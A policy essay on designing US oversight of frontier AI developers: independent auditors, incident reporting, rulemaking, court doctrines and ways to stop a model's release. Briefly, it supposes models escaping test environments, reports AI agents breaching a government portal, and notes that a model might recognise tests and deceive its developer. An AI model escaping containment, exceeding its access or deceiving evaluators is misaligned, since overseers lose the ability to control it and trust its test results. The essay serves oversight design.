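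Evaluators who work at a developer for a long time may also become too sympathetic to it. In 2009, David Beim, a Columbia business professor, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. One person he interviewed said that examiners started to take the bank's side within three weeks. Seven years at one AI developer would be far too long, especially when many evaluators might want a job there. Two years seems more sensible, with a separate team at the board's headquarters repeating some of the evaluators' tests.

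### Private auditors

The July FRONTIER Act gives most of this work to independent verification organisations. Under the House text, a very large developer must hire one and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The organisation sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a softer draft first. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

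Anthropic's draft bill uses a similar system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

The best argument for private auditors is that they can hire faster and know more. A federal agency takes about 100 days on average to hire someone, and a security clearance can add months. A private firm can make an offer in a week and isn't bound by a government salary limit. Private groups such as METR and Apollo Research have been testing frontier models since 2023, so they already have experienced staff. Several competing auditors might also try different methods, making them less likely to all miss the same problem. And if a president removed all the board's members, the auditors' work wouldn't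 automatically stop.

The FRONTIER Act would lose much of that speed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable organisation was licensed, a very large developer would have up to a year to hire a licensed assessor. Even if licensing took no time, the first assessment might not start for about 18 months. If the Under Secretary never licensed any organisation, developers would never have to hire one. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments sooner and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

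Some politicians and companies may not trust the existing auditors either. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some auditors for their close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. A developer that failed a test could easily use those ties to discredit the result, even if it was correct.

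Payment is a more serious problem, because an auditor with five possible customers can't afford to lose one. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, and the factories they audited polluted less.

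The FRONTIER Act has licences and conflict-of-interest rules for the organisations that assess models, but it lets each developer choose its own assessor. It also protects these organisations from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, which removes another reason for them to be careful. Congress could copy the Gujarat design and have the board assign auditors and pay them from developers' fees.

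### The Boeing 737 MAX

The strongest warning about handing this work to the private sector comes from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused new software, called MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work certifying the aircraft. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

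That year, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing gave the FAA no certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, describes the pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". At least four of the representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

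A committee of experts that the Transportation Department appointed after the first crashes considered delegation effective and doubted that more direct FAA involvement would have made the aircraft safer. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. But this argument about staff and cost is much weaker for AI, which has five main developers, than for aviation, where thousands of companies make parts and aircraft.

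The comparison with AI auditors is also imperfect because Boeing's representatives worked for Boeing. A licensed verification organisation would be a separate company that reported directly to the government, which should make it harder to hide a bad result. Using separate companies wouldn't solve the FAA's other problem: its engineers no longer knew enough about the design to ask the right questions. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check an auditor's findings, but another private auditor, or even the same one, would carry it out.

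A combination would work better. Private auditors could do the routine reviews of security and company procedures, while government testers ran the most dangerous tests and repeated a random sample of the rest. The board would then have staff who could tell a good audit from a bad one.

### Incident reports

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Large developers must also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

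The June draft allowed 15 days for incident reports, and other proposals that year allow up to 30. S.5061 sets no deadline because its incident reports are voluntary. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department, which would first have 180 days to decide which models and companies to cover.

Thirty days is too long to wait for a report of a problem that other developers may share. If a model escapes its test environment through a flaw in widely used software, every company running that software needs to know right away. But engineers rarely understand the cause after three days, so a 72-hour report will often lack detail. The FRONTIER Act requires little beyond the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether it involved internal use. It lets developers amend the report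 but doesn't clearly require them to. A better rule would require developers to send a short notice within 72 hours and a full account within 30 days, and to preserve their logs in the meantime.

Starting the reporting deadline when a developer learns of an incident also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI took about two months to discover that its agents had breached an Australian government portal in June, and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have started only after that discovery. Congress could also require developers to monitor their models for this kind of behaviour.

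People also report more when they don't expect to be punished for it. The FAA started a programme for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over them, took over the reports the next year. The FAA now generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI law could similarly send near-miss reports to the board's investigators rather than its enforcement staff, with exceptions for crimes and deliberate violations.

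### Documents, testimony and whistleblowers

The board needs subpoena power to demand information that companies leave out of their reports. If a company refuses to comply, the agency can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The Supreme Court has allowed such demands since the 1940s if the agency has authority over the subject, the request is specific enough and the information is relevant. The agency doesn't need evidence of a violation before issuing a subpoena.

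The July FRONTIER Act doesn't give the Under Secretary a general subpoena power. The government could obtain an auditor's full assessment and supporting materials, but the Under Secretary would have no clear right to a log that the auditor never asked for. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a much stronger information power, which would let the Secretary of Energy ask for a system's code, training data and weights, as well as details of how the developer trained it.

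The Paperwork Reduction Act could delay even a simple questionnaire. An agency normally needs the White House budget office's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The budget office's rules presume that a request to a whole industry reaches ten, so the board could need approval even if it questioned only five developers. A president could therefore slow down the board's questions without dismissing anyone. Congress can prevent this with a one-line exemption from the Act.

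Subpoenas work best when the board knows what to ask for, and employees can often tell it. In 2024, the press reported that OpenAI had made departing staff risk losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports. A statute should make any contract unenforceable if it stops someone from talking to the board, and should forbid companies from punishing employees who talk to it.

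The July FRONTIER Act has no such protection, although the June draft did. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new rules. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. But the Under Secretary must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public, so an engineer could risk their career to send a report that nobody is required to read.

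### Constitutional limits on inspections

The Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches also apply to business premises. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because the agency only has to show that it chose the business under a reasonable inspection plan.

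The Court has made an exception for "closely regulated" industries, where owners know to expect inspections. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a junkyard. It refused to add hotels, even though cities had regulated them for centuries. A court would probably not add frontier AI soon after Congress passed its first law on it.

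Patel also suggests how to write a legally safer statute. The Court objected that hotel owners had no chance to challenge a demand for their guest records before facing punishment. An AI law could give a developer, say, three days to take an objection to a judge, but require it to preserve everything the board had asked for. The board could get a warrant for a surprise visit. Resident evaluators raise a harder question because they would be on site every day. Nuclear plant operators accept inspectors as a condition of their licences, so a permanent presence would be easier to defend if Congress made it a condition of developing or releasing a frontier model.

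### Protecting secrets without hiding danger

Developers have good reasons to worry about the security of the information they hand over. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a matchbox-sized drive. Each extra copy increases the risk of theft. Testers could avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's servers, as long as the developer can't watch their tests and train the model to pass them. Tests that use nuclear secrets would require moving the model's weights to a classified government computer.

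Existing law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's trade secrets confidential and then reveals them. An AI law should therefore state from the start which facts the board may publish.

The bills mostly favor secrecy. The FRONTIER Act exempts auditors' assessments from public records requests. It lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the published versions, though they must describe and justify what they removed. The Act's clauses on the yearly compliance audit conflict, because two give the Under Secretary a redacted report and another requires an unredacted copy. S.5061 keeps incident reports confidential, and sharing one wouldn't waive a company's legal privileges. These protections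 should encourage companies to be frank, but NIST would also have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident.

Protections for company information can go too far, as they have at the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Before the commission publishes information that identifies a manufacturer, it usually has to notify the company, give it 15 days to comment, and take reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and fair. Companies' own hazard reports get even more protection. The commission can publish sooner if it finds that public safety requires it, but a company that objects can still delay publication or threaten to sue.

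In April 2019, the commission and Fisher-Price warned parents about the Rock 'n Play, a sloping infant sleeper, and mentioned ten deaths. Three days later, Consumer Reports linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths. It had found the connection because the commission accidentally sent it data that included manufacturers' names. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers that week.

An AI board under the same restrictions might have to spend two weeks negotiating over a press release before it could warn the public that a popular model helps people break into hospital networks. Congress could instead let the board name the developer and the model and describe the general danger as soon as it had reasonable evidence, while withholding details that would help an attacker. The developer could publish its reply at the same time. Some warnings would turn out to be wrong and cost a company sales,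 so the board should have to correct them as prominently as it issued them.

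## Making binding rules

Suppose the board learns from incident reports that three developers run hacking tests on machines that can reach the internet. It could order each of them to stop, but a fourth company could start doing the same thing the next day. A rule would bind every developer, including companies that don't exist yet. But federal rules usually take more than a year to make, and sometimes more than ten.

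### Where the power comes from

An agency can make binding rules only if a statute authorizes them, and the 2026 bills differ a lot in what they would let an agency require. The SAFE AI Act draft would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, while Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

The July FRONTIER Act is somewhere in between. It calls for rules on what developers' safety frameworks must contain, how private auditors are licensed, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. The Under Secretary could probably require every framework to describe how the company isolates its hacking tests, and the company would have to follow its own description. It is less clear that the Under Secretary could set specific requirements for the isolation.

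Senator Warner's AI Risk Board could only advise, and its advice might come late. The U.S. Senate text of S.5061 would require NIST to open the registry of models within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but would give the board 120 days to hold its first meeting. The registry could therefore open a month before the board begins to work out which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to register.

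### The steps

A rule on isolating hacking tests would go through these stages:

1. **Drafting.** The staff decide what to require and estimate the costs and benefits. No general law limits how long this takes. Some agencies first publish an advance notice, which asks the public questions before there is a draft.
2. **First White House review.** The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) normally has up to 90 days to examine an important draft, and can extend this.
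3. **Proposal and comment.** The agency publishes the draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days for comments.
4. **Revision.** The agency has to respond to every significant comment. If the final version contains something that nobody could have foreseen from the draft, a court may make the agency start again.
5. **Second White House review.** OIRA normally has up to another 90 days.
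6. **Publication.** A final rule usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a major rule, which generally means one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year.
7. **Challenges.** A developer can ask a court to strike the rule down, which often takes a year or more. Congress can also cancel a recent rule by simple majorities in both chambers, if the President signs.

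If OIRA took all the time it is allowed, the two reviews and a 60-day comment period would take 240 days, not counting drafting. That is longer than the 180 days the July FRONTIER Act allows for its three sets of rules. The Under Secretary could meet the deadline only if the White House finished its reviews early.

White House review can also change what rules require. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 12 rules that OIRA had reviewed. The review led to changes in ten of them, including changes to the text of the rule itself in about half of those ten. After OIRA approves a rule, it can still take weeks or months to be published, according to The Regulatory Review's *Predicting Regulatory Delay*.

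A January 2025 executive order requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one they issue. A new AI board wouldn't have any existing rules, so the Commerce Department would presumably have to identify ten of its own.

### How long rules take

Researchers disagree about how slow rulemaking is, mainly because they measure it from different starting points. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) challenged the common view that procedure has nearly paralysed federal agencies. They found a median of 12 months from proposal to final rule, which The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) presents as evidence that most rules move quickly. But their data stop at 1990, and the 12-month figure excludes the time before the draft is public.

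The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that rules took a median of 401 days from their first appearance in the government's published agenda of planned rules, not counting any time spent in court. Six of the rules it studied took more than ten years.

Cases like these make the averages much longer than the medians. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules took about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). With an advance notice, the average rose to 4.4 years, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. GAO followed 16 rules from the start of work and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly 14, though it warned that its sample wasn't representative.

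An AI safety rule would probably be slower than the median. It would easily pass the $100 million threshold, and developers would ask for more time to comment. An analysis in The Regulatory Review of 361 major rules found that agencies extended the comment period for 88 of them, and those 88 took 1,133 days on average, almost twice as long as the others. Extensions usually last weeks, so they can't explain most of that gap. Agencies probably extend the comment period for rules that were going to be difficult anyway.

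In 2026, the leading developers typically released a new frontier model every few months, and sometimes sooner. The table assumes one release every three months.

| Period | Length | New models from each developer |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act deadline for its rules | 6 months | 2 |
| Median from proposal to final rule (Yackee and Yackee) | 12 months | 4 |
| Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act draft takes effect | 18 months | 6 |
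| Average economically significant rule (Public Citizen) | 30 months | 10 |
| Average of 16 rules (GAO) | 48 months | 16 |

Eighteen months is fairly quick by federal standards but slow for AI, because a rule based on today's models could be six generations out of date when it arrives. If the delay is meant to give CAISI time to write standards, it makes sense for the duties that depend on those standards. But Congress could write a few simple duties into the statute itself, such as keeping logs and isolating hacking tests, and make them binding within a month.

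The July FRONTIER Act partly does this. The House text requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework within a year, and lists what the framework must cover. That duty doesn't depend on the Under Secretary's rules, so it would apply even if those rules were two years late.

### Interim final rules and good cause

An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects public comments. The Commerce Department used one in November 2026 to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The export-control statute exempts the department from the usual comment procedure. For a board in the same department to issue rules this way, an AI safety law would need its own exemption.

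Without specific authority from Congress to skip the public comment period, the board would have to rely on the good-cause exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs rulemaking. The exception lets an agency skip the comment period when waiting would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules over eight years without publishing a proposal first.

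Courts accept the exception most readily when lives are at risk. In Biden v. Missouri (2022), the Supreme Court allowed an interim final rule that required vaccination at many hospitals during the pandemic, although the agency had taken two months to prepare it. By contrast, a federal appeals court in 2012 threw out an interim rule that let one truck maker pay a penalty and keep selling engines that broke pollution limits, because the only emergency was the threat to that company's sales.

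An AI board's case for issuing a rule without first collecting comments would depend most on when it learned of the problem. If a model escaped through a flaw in widely used testing software, and other developers ran the same software, the board would have a strong case for a rule that took effect the next morning. If it had known about the flaw for a year, a judge would ask why it hadn't used that year to collect comments. If the judge cancelled the rule, developers would have no duty to fix the flaw until the board finished a new rule. The board could reduce this risk by publishing an ordinary proposal on the same day as the interim rule.

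Congress could also authorise interim rules directly, but it would have to do so explicitly, because a vague instruction to act quickly might not be enough. In Asiana Airlines v. FAA (1998), a case about air traffic control fees, a court let the FAA skip advance comments because the statute required it to publish the fees "as an interim final rule" and take comments afterwards.

### Deadlines

Congress often sets deadlines for agencies to finish rules, and agencies often miss them. A law signed in February 2008 gave the Transportation Department three years to issue a rule improving drivers' view behind their cars, after parents had backed over their own children. The department postponed the rule several times, and safety groups sued. In 2014 it issued the rule, which required rear-view cameras but didn't cover every new car until May 2018.

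A lawsuit can force a late agency to act, but a judge will usually set another date. A deadline works better if missing it automatically triggers a consequence. In 1984, Congress told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by certain dates, and banned burying the waste untreated if the standards weren't ready. This gave industry a reason to want the rules finished, and the EPA largely kept to the schedule.

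An AI law could work the same way. For example, if the board had no rule on isolation after a year, the law could allow developers to run hacking tests only on computers with no connection to any outside network. Most developers would find this very inconvenient and would want the board to write a more flexible rule.

*Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* found that agencies finished economically significant rules sooner when they closely involved a wider range of staff, such as lawyers and economists as well as technical experts. The rules they finished faster, though, also seemed more likely to lose in court. This is only a correlation, but an obvious explanation is that a rushed agency leaves some comments unanswered.

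### Setting the result and leaving the method open

A rule on isolation could list the approved network settings, or it could require that a skilled outside team, given two weeks and the model's own level of access, be unable to reach the internet from the test machines. Car safety rules often take the second approach. They limit the force on a dummy's head in a crash and let the manufacturer decide how to meet that limit.

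Rules of this kind need fewer updates, because a new network design doesn't make them obsolete. They also let a developer use a better method than any the board thought of. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, praises the July FRONTIER Act on similar grounds, because the act leaves technical standards to licensed auditors instead of fixing them in law.

A rule that requires a result works only if someone can measure that result. An outside team can test network isolation by trying to get out. It's much harder to test a rule that a model must not deceive its developer, since a model that recognises the test can pass it and still deceive the developer at other times. For risks like that, the board may have to require methods, such as keeping logs of the model's internal use, until better tests exist.

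### The electric-grid model

Congress could also let the industry draft the rules and give the board the power to approve them. The electricity industry has worked this way for almost 20 years.

In August 2003, a blackout that began with overgrown trees and failed alarm software in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary. In 2005, Congress made such standards binding and told FERC, the energy commission inside the Department of Energy, to choose an organisation to write them. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that had been writing the voluntary standards.

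Teams drawn mostly from the industry draft NERC's standards. A proposed standard then goes to a vote among ten groups, which include power companies, large and small customers, and government bodies, and needs two-thirds support. NERC's independent trustees adopt it and send it to FERC. FERC can approve it, reject it, or order NERC to write a standard on a specific problem, but FERC can't write or edit standards itself. Once FERC approves a standard, NERC can fine a company that breaks it, subject to FERC's review, and FERC can also enforce it directly.

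Making a binding rule this way can be fairly fast. In April 2013, gunmen shot up 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC finished early, and FERC approved the standard that November, about eight months after asking for it.

Binding cold-weather standards for the grid took much longer. After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, staff from FERC and NERC recommended that power plants prepare better for winter, but the industry settled for voluntary guidance. In February 2021, another freeze cut power to millions of Texans, and the state counted 246 deaths. FERC approved binding standards six months later. It might have acted sooner if it could have written standards itself, but it also could have ordered NERC to produce one at any time in those ten years.

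This arrangement is attractive for AI because developers know far more than any agency about how their own test environments work. It is close to the leading developers' idea of a self-regulatory organisation.

But the electricity industry has two features that AI lacks. Power companies share one network, so a careless company can black out its neighbours, who therefore want it to follow strict standards. An AI developer gains much less from a competitor's caution. NERC's register also includes more than a thousand companies with different interests, while AI has about five frontier developers. If those five had most of the votes, they could reject any standard that slowed them down.

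A version for AI would therefore need different voting rules. Developers could have a third of the votes, with the rest going to independent researchers and to organisations that would suffer from an accident, such as hospitals, banks and power companies. The board should also be able to rewrite a weak standard, or write one itself if the private body missed a deadline.

That last power would also help in court. In 2022, a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private body write national rules for horse racing, because the FTC could do little more than check that the rules were consistent with the statute. Congress responded by letting the FTC change the rules.

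### Hurdles to leave out

Congress has made rulemaking unusually hard for two agencies, and it could copy those restrictions into an AI law by accident or because industry asks for them.

Since 1975, the FTC has had to follow special procedures for most rules on unfair or deceptive practices. It has to publish an advance notice, show that the practice is widespread, and hold hearings at which companies can sometimes cross-examine witnesses. It proposed a rule on funeral prices in 1975 and finished it in 1982. It later spent over five years on a rule to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. In July 2025, an appeals court threw that rule out six days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives.

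The Consumer Product Safety Commission usually has to accept a voluntary industry standard if the standard would adequately reduce the danger and most companies are likely to follow it. Otherwise, the commission must show that its own rule is the least burdensome one that would work. In 2003, petitioners asked the commission to require a device on table saws that stops the blade when it touches a finger, and in 2023 the commission was still revising its proposal.

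The same commission wrote new standards for cribs in 28 months rather than two decades. Congress ordered it in 2008 to write rules for baby products under the ordinary procedure, and it finished the crib standards in December 2010. Cribs were also an easier case politically, since infants had died and manufacturers had recalled millions of cribs.

Deferring to voluntary standards would be especially risky for AI. If an AI board had to follow the product commission's procedure, the leading developers could point to their own standards under the White House Accord and argue that the board had no right to write stricter ones. The July FRONTIER Act avoids this problem with one sentence that puts its rules under the ordinary rulemaking procedure. If Congress placed the board inside the FTC, the law creating it would need a similar sentence.

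### What happens when a mandate is vague

Under the Chevron doctrine, which dates from 1984, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, but they don't have to accept it.

The July FRONTIER Act leaves terms such as "loss of control" undefined. Suppose the board decides that the term covers a four-minute escape, and a developer disagrees. Before 2024, a court would have accepted the board's definition if it was reasonable. Now a judge, who may have no technical training, would choose the best reading.

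Congress can still give the choice to the board by saying so in the statute. Under Loper Bright, a statute may let an agency define a term or decide what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then checks whether the agency stayed within its limits and explained its reasoning. Adding "as the Board defines by rule" after "loss of control" would therefore let the board define that term, subject to those checks.

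Another obstacle is the major questions doctrine. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide something of great economic and political importance. The EPA lost the case, having relied on a few general words in the Clean Air Act to push power companies away from coal.

Rules made under a new AI statute would be easier to defend, because Congress would clearly have had AI in mind. But a developer could still challenge a rule that went much further than the statute's wording. A limit on how fast companies may improve their models, for example, would affect hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. The SAFE AI Act draft explicitly grants the power to set such a limit, which would help a great deal in court. A board that inferred that power from a duty to promote "best practices" would probably lose.

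The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its power to make laws. In practice, a statute survives if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only one year, 1935.

The Supreme Court declined to tighten its limits on Congress delegating power to agencies in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Telephone companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the amount with help from a private company. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because Congress had given the FCC enough guidance about what the money was for, and the private company was only an adviser. The decision makes it easier to defend fees that an AI board collects from developers, even if the statute sets no fixed limit on them.

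The three dissenters were Justices Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. Gorsuch returned to the subject in Trump v. Slaughter, which let the President dismiss FTC commissioners at will. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, he asks in his separate opinion whether Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them, and suggests that courts may need to reconsider whether those grants of power are constitutional.

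That question fits old agencies better than a new board, because a Congress that created an AI board in 2027 would know that the President could remove its members. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, whose vote might decide a future case, also seems to lean against a stricter nondelegation rule. He wrote in Consumers' Research that broad grants of power worry him more when the agency is independent of the President. Few agencies are independent after Slaughter. Such a rule is therefore possible but doesn't look likely soon.

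### Two sample clauses

These two clauses would each give the board power to make rules.

> **Clause A.** The Board may issue any rule it considers appropriate to ensure that artificial intelligence is safe and benefits the public.

> **Clause B.** Within one year, the Board shall issue rules requiring developers of covered models to prevent (1) theft of model weights and (2) a model's access to outside computers without their owners' permission. The rules shall reduce these risks as far as technically feasible, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction. The Board may define "access" by rule. If other measures are inadequate, the rules may limit the computing power a developer uses for automated AI research.

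Suppose the board used each clause to limit the computing power for automated research. Under Clause A, a developer would argue that Congress wouldn't have used the word "appropriate" to give the board control over the pace of a whole industry. The developer would probably win under the major questions doctrine, without the court needing to strike down the clause. Clause A might also survive a nondelegation challenge, since the Supreme Court has upheld laws that told agencies to act in the "public interest". It would then remain in force but be useless for the board's most important decisions.

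Clause B names the limit on computing power, so the developer would have to argue about evidence instead. The board would need to show that other measures were inadequate and that the limit would reduce one of the two risks. The clause also specifies how strict the rules should be, which answers the nondelegation argument. It lets the board define the term that developers are most likely to dispute.

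The drawback of Clause B is that it covers only two dangers. If a model turned out to be very good at helping people make pathogens, the board could not use this clause to write a rule about it. Congress should list at least the other dangers it already knows about, but it would have to pass another law to add any it missed.

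## Stopping or conditioning a release

Rules bind every developer but take a year or more to issue. When a dangerous model is two weeks from release, the board needs to issue an order to its developer instead. The proposals in Congress offer four main ways to stop such a release. They differ in who has to prove what, and in what happens if nobody decides in time.

### Four designs

**Licensing.** Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would forbid the release of an advanced model until the regulator approves it, according to Hashim and colleagues. The developer would have to make the case for its model. Similarly, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would keep a system off the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

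The SAFE AI Act draft would require developers' models to meet government standards. After testing, the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but would have to justify the block. Representative Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, wants companies to "show they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs).

**Corrective orders.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so the government would step in when it found a problem with a particular model. Under the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the developer could remove the danger, the order would have to describe how. At a hearing,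 the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would let the government block a model only with a court order, which would require showing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Senator Ted Cruz also prefers to leave the decision to judges.

The draft that Cruz negotiated with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar falls between the last two designs. According to Stan, the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could then challenge the block in federal court. The developer would therefore have to sue, and its model would normally stay off the market in the meantime. The talks stalled before the negotiators settled how much power the government would have.

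### One model under each design

Suppose a developer called Brightwater submits a model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 45. On day 30, testers find that the model can break into a well-defended company network by itself. Brightwater objects that the testers gave the model a password no real attacker would have, and that its safeguards would stop ordinary customers from using the model this way.

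The table is based on the assumptions that the licensing law has no deadline, officials need about a week to act, and the corrective order follows the July FRONTIER Act.

| Day | Licensing | Block after testing | Corrective order | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release is illegal without approval | Brightwater may release on day 45 if the model meets the standards | Brightwater may release on day 45 | Brightwater may release on day 45 |
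| 30 | Regulator can withhold approval | Testers alert the Secretary | Auditor has 72 hours to alert the Secretary | Testers alert government lawyers |
| 33 | Brightwater submits its reply | Secretary asks for Brightwater's reply | Secretary gives notice and a chance to fix the problem | Lawyers prepare evidence |
| 38 | Regulator is still deciding | Secretary can block the release | Secretary can issue a provisional order, which takes effect at once | Government asks a judge for a temporary order |
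| 42 | Regulator is still deciding | Brightwater can sue | Brightwater can ask for a hearing | Judge grants or refuses the order |
| 45 | No release without approval | Release, unless the Secretary has blocked it | Release, unless the Secretary has issued an order | Release, unless the judge has stopped it |
| 70 | Perhaps still no decision | A judge may be reviewing the block | Hearing decision is nearly due | Temporary order has run out, so the judge must have decided on a longer one |

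A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Brightwater has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If Brightwater applied on day 42, the Secretary would have to decide by day 72. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after making a new finding. Brightwater couldn't ask a court to review the evidence until the final order, so it could lose about a month of sales before a judge looked at the case.

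The designs differ most when an official does nothing. Under licensing, Brightwater's model stays off the market, while under the other three designs it goes on sale on day 45 if it meets any applicable standards. Licensing therefore protects the public best from a board that is slow, short of staff or too friendly with the developer. But it also gives a hostile president the easiest way to punish a company, by telling the board to leave its application unanswered.

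The burden of proof could also decide the case. Suppose the testers think there's a 60 percent chance that a real attacker could do what the model did in the test. A licensing board could refuse approval on that evidence, but a judge might well say that it doesn't prove an imminent catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even hacking tests lack agreed methods. Disputes like this would therefore be common, and the side with the burden of proof would often lose them.

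### The argument for judges

Federal judges have life tenure, so they are among the few officials the President can't dismiss after *Trump v. Slaughter*. They hear both sides and usually publish their reasons. A developer that has quarrelled with the White House, such as Anthropic, would value these protections a lot. The Center for American Progress notes that the government had already acted against Anthropic in a dispute over a contract for classified work.

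Courts can move quickly when they have to. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If the FTC wants to stop the merger before it closes, it has to ask a judge. On 12 June 2023, it asked a federal court in California to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard. One judge temporarily blocked the deal the next day. Another heard five days of evidence and, four weeks after the FTC filed, refused to block the deal for longer.

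An AI case would be harder. The FTC had studied that merger for more than a year, while Brightwater's testers would have 15 days. Some of their evidence might be secret, and the judge would have to choose between experts who disagreed about a test invented a month earlier. Wrongly allowing a release could also be irreversible, because a court can break up a merged company but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

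Judges also can't help if the President tells the Attorney General not to sue a friendly company.

A reasonable compromise would let the board stop a release for 30 days on its own authority, with written reasons, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. If the board stopped Brightwater's model on day 38, the judge would have until day 68 to rule on an extension, slightly more time than the court needed for Microsoft. The statute should also make the board publish a decision on every model it tests, so that the public can at least see when it does nothing.

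### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear power shows how licensing works when a mistake could be catastrophic. Anyone who wants to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and has to show that the plant would adequately protect the public.

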